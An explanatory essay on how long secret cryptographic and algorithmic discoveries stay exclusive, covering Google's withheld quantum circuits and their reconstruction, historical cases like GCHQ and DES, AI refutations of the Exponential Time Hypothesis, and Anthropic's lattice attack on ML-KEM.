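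In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits made a false proof that Google's published software accepted. The company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* presents a proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would be better than both of Google's. The actual circuit contained about six million Toffoli gates, but Trail of Bits had found mistakes in the checking program that let it hide gates from the count and use operations that no quantum computer could perform. A count of zero would have made a specialist suspicious, but a forger could have used the same mistakes to claim a believable number.

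Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits said that the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. But for about two weeks, an outsider who had only the proof could not have told a real advance from a fake one. The original proof was good evidence only to people who already trusted Google not to exploit mistakes in its program.

The proof was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust scientific experts, but Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move that trust to programming languages, compilers and the software that produces the proofs. The company also said it could find the mistakes only because Google had released the checking program with good documentation. If the program had been secret, its flaws might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

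Even so, defenders could act on Google's claim. A company that relies on elliptic curves has to replace them whatever the circuits look like, and a lower estimate of the resources needed to break them gave it a reason to hurry. The claim was less useful for detailed planning, because the proof covered one curve and defenders had no design from which to judge how much further the required resources might fall. Ivezic, a consultant who advises companies on quantum risks, warned in *Google Quantum AI Achieves 10x Reduction in Resources to Break Bitcoin’s Cryptography* that defenders would find it harder to make their own assessments if other teams copied Google. Trail of Bits argued that a proof can show that a repair is important but cannot replace the eventual release of technical details, which defenders also use.

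### The reconstruction

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published at the start of June, presents circuits almost the same size as Google's, with a full explanation and the code. Schrottenloher, who works at the French research institute Inria, did not have access to Google's design.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
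|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

His circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about 10% fewer gates. They gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs, although his simulation treated the standard arithmetic components as ordinary functions and did not run every gate. He also described a version for curves over any prime field, which needs about 50% more gates and lets users of other curves estimate their exposure. The reconstruction also removed most of the doubt the forgery had raised, since anyone could inspect a circuit of about the size Google had claimed.

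Google had already published the main idea. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, October 2025) presented more efficient circuits for an existing quantum algorithm that fits polynomials to data, including a way to do part of its arithmetic in less space. Four of these researchers also worked on the withheld circuits. The attack on elliptic curves relies on similar arithmetic, and according to the paper's abstract, as revised in November 2026, the improvements apply to Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms. Schrottenloher credits the paper with the central idea of his design.

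Google would also have had to withhold this earlier paper to give the circuits a better chance of staying secret, even though the paper was not mainly about encryption. Quantum algorithms share a small set of components, such as adders and multipliers, so improving one algorithm often reveals how to improve another.

### Gidney's case for publishing

Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the more efficient attack, gave his own account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), published the day the reconstruction came out. He recalled that he made the discovery about a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual, but met objections, which he took seriously. He thought it unlikely that a quantum computer able to break encryption would exist within years, but he put the chance above 10%, and in that case some companies might not replace their cryptography in time. The zero-knowledge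 proof was a compromise, and he and his colleagues did not expect the secret to last the year.

Gidney now thinks that such proofs are a poor way to keep a secret, and he concluded that "we should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution attracts attention, and he thought that in a field as small as quantum computing this could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Like Aaronson, he thinks that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Anyone willing to use violence can also learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten for the details.

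Events soon supported his point about attention. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to shrink a point-addition circuit. Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, helped organise the contest. By 26 July the best entry used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates. The contest scored entries by multiplying those two numbers, and this entry's score was less than half that of Google's circuit.

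That comparison makes the contest results look better than they are, because the contest's task was somewhat easier than the one Google's circuits perform. But the organisers and contestants also built a version suited to the full attack. It used 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, both still below Google's figures, and failed on about 0.2% of inputs. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, later reported a circuit with 1,419 qubits and 1.36 million gates that had no detected failures in 100,000 tests. Nobody has yet assembled and tested the complete attack from either circuit. For the full algorithm, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites an estimate by Initio Intelligence of 24.9 to 28.2 million gates, about a third of Google's totals.

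The contest gives less support to the idea that knowing a solution exists is half the work of finding it. The contestants cut the circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002 while still using an older method for the most resource-intensive arithmetic. They reached 1,168 only after adopting the method that Khattar and colleagues had introduced and Schrottenloher had adapted. Technical details evidently save a lot of work, so successfully keeping them secret might slow an attacker considerably.

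### Who could have used the details

Saving attackers the work of designing a circuit does harm only if they can run it, and nobody had a large enough quantum computer in 2026. Ivezic estimated in *Google Quantum AI Achieves 10x Reduction in Resources to Break Bitcoin’s Cryptography* that the machine described in Google's paper would need roughly 500 times as many qubits as the largest devices yet demonstrated. A government or company that could build one would almost certainly also employ people who could design the circuit. So very few attackers were in the group that Shevlane and Dafoe worried about most, those who can use a result but could not have found it.

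Published circuits would help more attackers if companies rented out large quantum computers, because a thief could then buy time on one without knowing much about circuits. Google could also fairly reply that a published design can't be withdrawn, and that somebody may use it in ten years. But defenders could use open circuits immediately to check Google's estimates, work out the resources needed to attack other curves and see how quickly those requirements were falling. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long and colleagues gave much the same reasons for reporting their results openly. In 2026 the details probably helped defenders a little more than attackers. The balance would be different if a large quantum computer existed and much of the world still relied on elliptic curves.

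### What two months were worth

Google's circuits stayed secret for 63 days after the company announced them, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*. Ivezic concluded that hiding a circuit while publishing what it achieves is a contradiction, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from one company's failure to keep one secret, in a field where the ingredients were already public and other researchers had not agreed to keep quiet.

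Shevlane and Dafoe offer some support for Google. They argue that researchers should not justify publishing by saying that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, but should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. If every team had done as Google asked, Schrottenloher would have published a proof too, and the design might still be secret. But such a rule would also have had to cover general research on quantum arithmetic, and researchers everywhere would have had to obey it. Trail of Bits mentions that Han Luo and colleagues released a different space-saving design, with code, days after Google's announcement.

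Two months of secrecy can be useful. According to Trail of Bits, the recommended practice for software is to wait about 30 days after releasing a patch before publishing full details, so that users have time to install it. If the operator of an online service could repair a flaw in six weeks, keeping the flaw secret for two months would protect every customer.

Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes much longer than the two-month delay. Google plans to finish its move to post-quantum cryptography in 2029. As Long and colleagues note, American guidance calls for sensitive federal systems to replace their digital signatures by 2031, and a draft from NIST would stop allowing the older methods after 2035. Two months is about a twentieth of the time to even the earliest of these dates. Babbush and colleagues estimate that as many as 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable, many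 because their owners have lost the keys, and no period of secrecy would be long enough to protect those. Since no attacker had a suitable machine during the two months, the delay almost certainly prevented no thefts.

Complete silence might have kept the method secret for longer. Gidney had it for most of a year before March 2026, and no outsider published an equivalent in that time. But defenders would have kept planning around an attack that needed about 20 times as much hardware. Google wanted to warn them convincingly, though a convincing warning would also draw other researchers' attention to the problem.

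The same method of disclosure would work less well once large quantum computers exist, which is when a delay could prevent thefts. Gidney thinks it would then be foolish for someone to announce that they alone knew a much more efficient attack, because of what others might do to get it. The proof would also be weaker evidence. Its own security depends on elliptic curves, as Babbush and colleagues acknowledge, so the owner of a large enough quantum computer could forge one.

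## How long a secret method stays exclusive

Google had its elliptic-curve circuits to itself for roughly a year before Schrottenloher reconstructed them, and for most of that year the public did not know they existed.

A method's exclusive period runs from its first discovery until a second party has it. The public may learn who was first much sooner or much later than that. In the 1970s, British codebreakers had the main ideas of public-key cryptography to themselves for a few years, but the public didn't learn of their work until 1997. A company cares mostly about the exclusive period, because that is how long it can profit from being the only one with the method. Anyone using public evidence to judge what is possible also cares about how long the public stays unaware.

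### How exclusivity ends

A rival may discover a secret method independently. The method may leak because an employee changes jobs, a spy steals it, or somebody leaves a document where others can read it. Or a rival may infer it by studying a product that uses it, or by noticing that people who used to publish on a subject have stopped.

AI tools may have added another kind of leak, since a mathematician who types a half-finished idea into a chatbot puts it on someone else's computers. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

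### A simple model

Suppose that n rivals could find a method, and that each is equally likely to find it in any given week, however long it has already been trying. Let r be the rate at which a single rival succeeds, so that a rate of 0.5 a year means two years of work on average. Then

expected exclusive time = 1 / (n × r)

If four rivals each find the method at a rate of 0.5 a year, the expected time until one of them does is 1 / (4 × 0.5) = 0.5 years, or six months. If an announcement that the method exists doubles each rival's rate, the expected time falls to three months.

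How long a secret lasts varies widely around the average. The chance that a secret survives for t years is e^(−nrt). If the average is six months, half of all secrets end within about four months and 14% last more than a year.

Leaks add to the rate at which secrets are lost. If a method leaks at a rate of 0.5 a year, the secret with four rivals lasts 1 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.4 years on average, so perfect security would extend it by only about five weeks. But a method that just one rival could find, at a rate of 0.05 a year, would stay secret for an average of 20 years without leaks and less than two with them. Security is therefore most valuable for ideas that few outsiders are close to finding.

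The model assumes a steady rate of rediscovery, which is unrealistic. A rival may have no chance of finding the method until somebody publishes a missing ingredient, and an excellent chance afterwards. The model also assumes that rivals work separately, which is a worse problem now that many of them use similar AI models.

### Rivals who share an AI model

On 23 July 2026, two teams that didn't know about each other submitted papers proving the same result in quantum cryptography, three hours and 18 minutes apart. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which aims to stop an eavesdropper from splitting one encrypted message into two that can both be read once the key is revealed. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the first paper, and Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the second.

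Ragavan and Sahai had heard about the open question at the same institute in Berkeley earlier that month, and both teams credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the central ideas. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, but this time he needed only about two weeks. He directed the model in two-hour stretches, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built to propose and criticise solutions, yet both teams reached the same result. Ananth was not surprised, since everybody has access to the model.

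Four rivals who rely on the same AI model behave more like one rival than like four. As long as the model can't solve a problem, all of them fail, and a secret solution may stay exclusive for longer than the simple estimate, which treats the rivals as independent. Once a new version can solve the problem, they may all find the solution within days.

Suppose that half of a company's secret methods are ones any user of the latest AI model would find, and these stay exclusive for two weeks, while the other half stay exclusive for six months on average. The overall average is a little over three months, which is a poor estimate for either group. The company could better estimate how long a method will stay exclusive by considering how it found the method. If an AI model that its rivals can also use did most of the work, the company should expect them to find the method soon.

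### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

The best-known case of a long-hidden discovery began at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. In January 1970 James Ellis showed that public-key cryptography was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, essentially the scheme now known as RSA. A few weeks later Malcolm Williamson worked out how two people could agree on a key over a line anyone could tap.

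GCHQ kept all of this secret, though it told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method of key agreement in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA in 1977. Ellis's idea stayed exclusive to the two agencies for less than seven years, Cocks's scheme for about three and a half, and Williamson's for less than three. These figures are upper limits, because researchers have a method for some time before they publish it; Diffie had the basic idea in 1975.

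The British work became public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. This was 24 years after Cocks's discovery and about 20 years after the method had stopped being exclusive. Keeping the work secret for those 20 years did not protect the method, since anybody could read about RSA in a textbook. But it left the public believing, wrongly, that academics had invented public-key cryptography and taken the agencies by surprise. Anyone who used that history to judge how far secret research was ahead of open research would have underestimated the lead.

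GCHQ also seems to have benefited little in practice from its lead, partly because the arithmetic was difficult for the computers of the time.

### Differential cryptanalysis

A secret about attacking ciphers lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 IBM's designers knew about a powerful attack that cryptographers now call differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than they would by chance reveal information about the key.

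IBM's team designed the internal tables of DES to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack the NSA already knew about. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990 and noticed that DES withstood it far better than similar ciphers did. In a 1994 paper, Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed that this was deliberate. He explained that publishing the design criteria would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, reducing the United States' advantage in cryptography.

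IBM and the NSA had the method to themselves for about 16 years, and roughly 20 years passed before one of the designers described the history in print. DES was public throughout that time, and its tables contained clues to the method. Critics could see that the tables were not random, but many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. Nobody outside IBM and the NSA is known to have worked out the attack from the tables. Biham and Shamir understood the tables only after they had found the attack independently.

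The secrecy harmed cipher designers who didn't know about differential cryptanalysis. In 1987, the Japanese company NTT introduced a cipher called FEAL, which proved highly vulnerable to the attack. If IBM had published the method in the 1970s, FEAL's designers could have tested their cipher against it before offering FEAL to customers. But intelligence agencies would also have faced better foreign ciphers, which the NSA presumably wanted to avoid.

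### Physicists who stopped publishing

Leo Szilard tried to keep fission research out of the journals, but failed at first because not everyone would agree. Early in 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris to withhold its measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. These neutrons determine whether a chain reaction is possible. The group refused and published its estimate in *Nature* that April. Within days, two German physicists wrote to their country's war office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Szilard's colleagues in New York also published, since withholding their results alone achieved nothing.

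American physicists had more success with secrecy in 1940, when they set up a committee to which journal editors sent sensitive papers. The committee kept many papers out of print, including the first on plutonium, which physicists submitted in 1941 but which did not appear until 1946.

The gap in the journals was itself evidence of secret work. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, went to a library to see how foreign colleagues had responded to his work. They had published nothing, and the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject altogether. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to say so.

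Flerov learned that a secret programme existed, but not how to build a bomb. He noticed the silence because many well-known people had stopped publishing at the same time on a subject that had recently been busy. A company that withheld a single paper would leave no such gap. Soviet intelligence had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a uranium bomb in 1941, before Flerov noticed the silence. Stolen designs later helped the Soviet Union test its own weapon in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The public learned about the American programme in August 1945, years after a rival government had begun reading secret files on the bomb.

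### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the successful ones, and that o1 did better with more time to think. It withheld the training details. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

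The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, with a paper explaining its training method. On a set of competition mathematics problems that both companies used, R1 scored 79.8% and a later version of o1 scored 79.2%. The method was fairly simple. For mathematics and programming, where software can check the final answer, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and let it discover useful ways of reasoning.

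It is hard to say how independently DeepSeek worked. It had published the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, before o1 came out, which points to independent work. But rivals knew from OpenAI's announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, and that it worked better with more computation. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the answers of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid. DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by imitating OpenAI's reasoning, most of which OpenAI had hidden. Because OpenAI never published its method, nobody outside can confirm that the two methods are the same, but DeepSeek did reach a similar result about four months after o1 came out.

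The exclusive period was longer than 130 days if counted from the discovery. News reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning that seems to have led to o1. If OpenAI had the essential method by then, it was the only developer with it for up to 14 months, including about ten before it announced o1.

| Method | First found | Public rediscovery | Exclusive for | Public unaware of who was first for |
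|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea (Ellis) | 1970 | 1976 | under 7 years | nearly 28 years |
| RSA-type scheme (Cocks) | 1973 | 1977 | about 3½ years | 24 years |
| Key agreement (Williamson) | 1974 | 1976 | under 3 years | nearly 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years | about 20 years |
| Training of reasoning models | perhaps late 2023 | January 2025 | 4 to 14 months | up to 10 months |

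There are certainly more rivals now than in 1974, when very few people outside governments studied cryptography, and they have more in common. But these cases are not enough to estimate r, or to conclude that secrets now last months instead of years. In the simple model, one secret that lasted three years is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average anywhere between about ten months and more than a century. The list also leaves out every method that is still secret and every one whose first discoverer never came forward, so it probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

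### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the newest case, the exclusive period may have lasted less than a day. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. Anthropic published its own refutation hours later. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* that both companies dated their discoveries to 16 October.

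The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each with at most three parts. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which for 100 variables is about 10³⁰. Cleverer algorithms need about 1.31ⁿ steps, or some 500 billion for 100 variables, but each added variable still multiplies that number by about 1.31. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Their hypothesis is that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in 2^(εn) steps.

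Both new algorithms count all the solutions of a puzzle, which is at least as hard as finding one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

where O stands for a constant factor that does not depend on n. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below εn for any fixed ε, and the hypothesis is false. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant, the fraction is 4/4 at n = 65,536, which saves nothing at all. It reaches 8/16, or one half, only at n = 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

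The constants in OpenAI's algorithm are so large that it saves nothing over brute force on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated from the choices in OpenAI's paper that the version in the main text simply tries every combination until the input has about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. He reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a second version, in an appendix, is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions), a number with more than 39,000 digits.

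Anthropic's algorithm is no more usable. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Claude models, estimates how large a problem must be before the algorithm beats the best older algorithms, rather than brute force. In a favourable case with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's improvements lower this crossover point from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates a crossover point of 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables even after those improvements, and he argues that no algorithm built on the same plan could win below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* gives a threshold of only 10 million variables, which neither calculation supports.

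No company could have profited from keeping such an algorithm secret, and no attacker could have used it. Tamindir, citing TechCrunch, writes that one of the first questions Ryan Williams of MIT asked OpenAI was whether the result affected encryption, and that OpenAI had checked and was reasonably confident it did not.

Secrecy would still have harmed researchers, who would have gone on building on a false assumption. Hundreds of papers prove that a problem has no fast algorithm if the hypothesis is true. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need further examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But Brunner and colleagues show that many of the results survive in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis from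 1990. It rules out only algorithms that reduce the exponent from n to a fixed lower power such as n^0.99, and the new algorithms don't reduce it that much.

### How far outsiders have checked the refutations

Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. A proof that passes is very unlikely to contain a faulty step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than its paper claims, one with log log n squared. Either running time would refute the hypothesis. Szeider, who did not judge the proof itself, found that the Lean statement correctly expresses this weaker result.

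OpenAI asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams to lead an outside review. They work without pay and have signed no confidentiality agreement. According to Enter.co, they wrote that their participation was not a certification and asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. Williams told reporters that he would have preferred academics to choose the reviewers. Paturi told AFP, in an interview that appears in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that a company's announcement could not replace the judgement of the research community. The group planned an online conference before the end of 2026.

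Specialists writing in November disagreed about how settled the refutation was. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says that both preprints "claim" to refute it, while *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) refers to "reported" algorithms and makes one of its results conditional on OpenAI's theorem. The refutation is probably right, since two proofs have been machine-checked and an experienced group accepts it, but the human review was still unfinished.

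### Whether the two discoveries were independent

No one can tell from a correct proof when or how a company found it. Impagliazzo told reporters he was completely shocked that everything had happened on the same day. In the simple model, if four rivals each find a method at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance that one of them finds it within a day of the first discovery is only about 1 in 180. AI models were producing hundreds of mathematical results that autumn, so the chance of a coincidence somewhere among them was higher, but a common cause still seems more likely than luck.

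An obvious explanation is that both companies had just built models strong enough for the problem and were trying them on famous open questions. The hypothesis was a natural target, and Williams had publicly doubted it for years. The physics result that OpenAI announced the same day fits this explanation. GeekWeek reports that researchers from Anthropic and Northwestern University, who were working openly with AI, were already close to a proof in the same area.

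The dates are also less exact than they look. OpenAI says its model produced the refutation on 16 October and the Lean check finished the next day. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm on the 16th without human input. Finding a core algorithm and completing a proof are different events, so the two discoveries may have been some days apart if both were dated by the same milestone.

The best evidence that neither company copied the other is that the algorithms differ. Majdoddin finds that OpenAI's algorithm lies outside the class of methods that includes Anthropic's, and that its crossover point follows a different pattern. He traces the log log n factor in Anthropic's bound to a standard preliminary step that thins out the clauses, which could explain why the two algorithms have the same running time without copying. Differences in method can't rule out a hint, however. A researcher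 who heard that a rival had refuted the hypothesis would know that the problem was worth a lot of computing time, and the proof would show no trace of that knowledge.

GeekWeek reports that three academics spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before its release, so people outside the company already knew about it. If Anthropic's date is right, nothing the academics said could have contributed to Anthropic's discovery. Anthropic's paper mentions that OpenAI claimed to have proved a similar result independently at about the same time.

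If the dates are right, the method was exclusive for less than a day, and the public did not know about it for ten days. OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by hiding the algorithm from Anthropic, but it could have kept it from everyone else for much longer if Anthropic had also kept it secret.

Outsiders can't yet confirm those dates. GeekWeek reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's design, its instructions or the computing power it used. The raw data that OpenAI promised may show when its model did the work, but outsiders would need similar records from Anthropic, and both companies control their own logs. A company could make a future claim easier to check if, on the day its model finds a proof, it published a fingerprint of the proof like the one Google published for its circuits. The fingerprint would confirm that the proof existed by that day without revealing it, but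 would not show whether the company had already heard about a rival's success.

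## The encryption discoveries of November and December 2026

No attacker could have used the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, but within six weeks AI companies had results that bore more directly on encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems. The attack would take far too long to threaten any real system. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. As of 4 December, nobody had published those discoveries or named the algorithms concerned. Many people confused the published attack with the unpublished discoveries. Others believed a rumour that a company had broken RSA, but no evidence for it has appeared.

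### From HAWK to the lattice papers

Anthropic's July attacks on the proposed signature scheme HAWK and on a weakened AES put nobody's data at risk. NIST can reject HAWK, or its designers can change it, before anyone depends on it. Full AES scrambles each block of data in 10 to 14 rounds, depending on key length, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

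In September Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The work took about 10 days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The RSA keys that protect websites usually have 2,048 bits. Factoring a number of that size would take tens of billions of times as much work by the standard formula for the best published method, so the same chips would need roughly a billion years. Breaking those keys would therefore take a much better algorithm, not just more hardware.

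The lattice results were more sensitive than those of July because ML-KEM is already in use. Google's Chrome browser sets up secure connections by default with ML-KEM and an older elliptic-curve method, X25519, according to Hindustan Times' *AI didn't crack encryption that protects the internet*. An internal research version of Claude found the new attack. Anthropic shared the results privately on 16 November, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Nearly two dozen cryptographers set up CIRG later that month to help the world deal with possible breaks, and several of its members were among the recipients of the results.

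### Two weeks of rumour

News of the results spread almost at once. Martin (2026) writes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours had been building for two weeks before the papers appeared, so the rumours began on about the day Anthropic shared the results. A cryptography workshop at MIT that month had a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results".

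On 24 November Scott Aaronson wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard many rumours that one or both of the leading laboratories could factor large numbers efficiently on an ordinary computer, which would break RSA. He did not know how much to believe them, and he has since struck the comment through. But he was "virtually certain" that the laboratories were holding at least one important result about cryptography (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026), and he was right. Publications including *Nature* and *The Guardian* quoted him, and much of the public remembered the factoring rumour better than his doubts.

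Four days later Franz Bruckhoff, an app developer, posted that he had heard a leading AI laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Neither offered evidence, and no laboratory had claimed such a result.

On 29 November an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the newly formed CIRG. Hours later an organiser of the MIT workshop renamed the session on Anthropic's results "Discussion". People online took both events as signs that something serious was coming, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began to examine the claims about RSA. The organiser was trying to be discreet but gave outsiders a clue, as physicists did when they stopped publishing on fission.

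Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title. The hash, a fingerprint of the kind that Google published for its circuits, would let him prove later that he had known the title, without revealing it in the meantime. But anyone can guess a title, hash the guess and check for a match. Michael DeBono found the title this way with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Now It Can Be Told*, and this revealed the paper's subject. The title described unusually fast quantum algorithms for certain lattices, including some structured ones, and did not mention RSA.

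The title of a specialist paper contains mostly predictable words, and a computer can test huge numbers of combinations. Hoskinson could have prevented the guess by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it and keeping the string secret until later. A company that posts the hash of a complete proof runs much less risk, because nobody is likely to guess every character of a long document.

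Some people who knew the result tried to correct the rumour about RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. Steven Murdoch of University College London, who was not among those who knew the result, said much the same and added that there were credible claims about lattices.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's share price rose 15%, Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. The timing does not prove that the rumours caused the rise, but it helps explain why some people suspected Anthropic of being in no hurry to deny them, since a false story about a company's abilities can enrich its shareholders for a few days. Anthropic published its four papers on the evening of 30 November.

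### How the lattice attack works at different sizes

ML-KEM depends on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose someone chooses some secret whole numbers and publishes a long list of linear equations about them. Anyone who remembers school algebra can recover the numbers by adding and subtracting equations. But if every equation is off by a small random amount, the same procedure combines the errors until they obscure the answer. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve large cases with these errors.

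The equations would make the public key very long, so the designers of ML-KEM gave them a regular structure. They arranged the secret numbers in blocks of n. A rule turns any block into n related ones by repeatedly moving every number along one place and bringing the last number to the front with its sign reversed. With n = 4, the block (a, b, c, d) becomes (−d, a, b, c), then (−c, −d, a, b), and so on. Publishing one block therefore lets anyone work out all n. Cryptographers call n the degree and k, the number of blocks in the secret, the rank.

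Anthropic's algorithm exploits this structure. CIRG gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. If the rank stays fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Cryptographers had expected the cost of attacking these lattices to grow exponentially with n, even for a quantum computer.

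What this means for real keys depends on the constant that the O conceals. Call it c, and let it include the effect of the rank. The cost is then n^(c × log₂ n). ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so

256^(8c) = 2^(64c)

If c were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ operations, a large but not absurd number. If c were 2, it would take 2¹²⁸, about as many as trying every key of the smallest version of AES, which is roughly the level of security that the smallest version of ML-KEM is supposed to provide. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the smallest versions of both standards, which puts c well above 15.

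Small reductions in c greatly reduce the number of operations an attack needs. Halving c reduces that number to its square root, so an attack of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would become one of 2⁵⁰⁰. Getting below 2¹²⁸ would mean cutting c to about an eighth of its present value, and the improvements CIRG expects may fall well short of that. Its estimate is also provisional, because the reviewers had about two weeks and used AI models to help them optimise the attack.

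As an invented example of when the new attack would become faster than an older one, suppose the older attack takes 2^(n/2) operations at some fixed rank and c is 16.

| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (in use) | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The new attack starts to beat the old one somewhere above n = 4,096, where neither is close to feasible. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it outperforms the alternatives only on inputs too large to arise in practice, and CIRG uses the term for this one.

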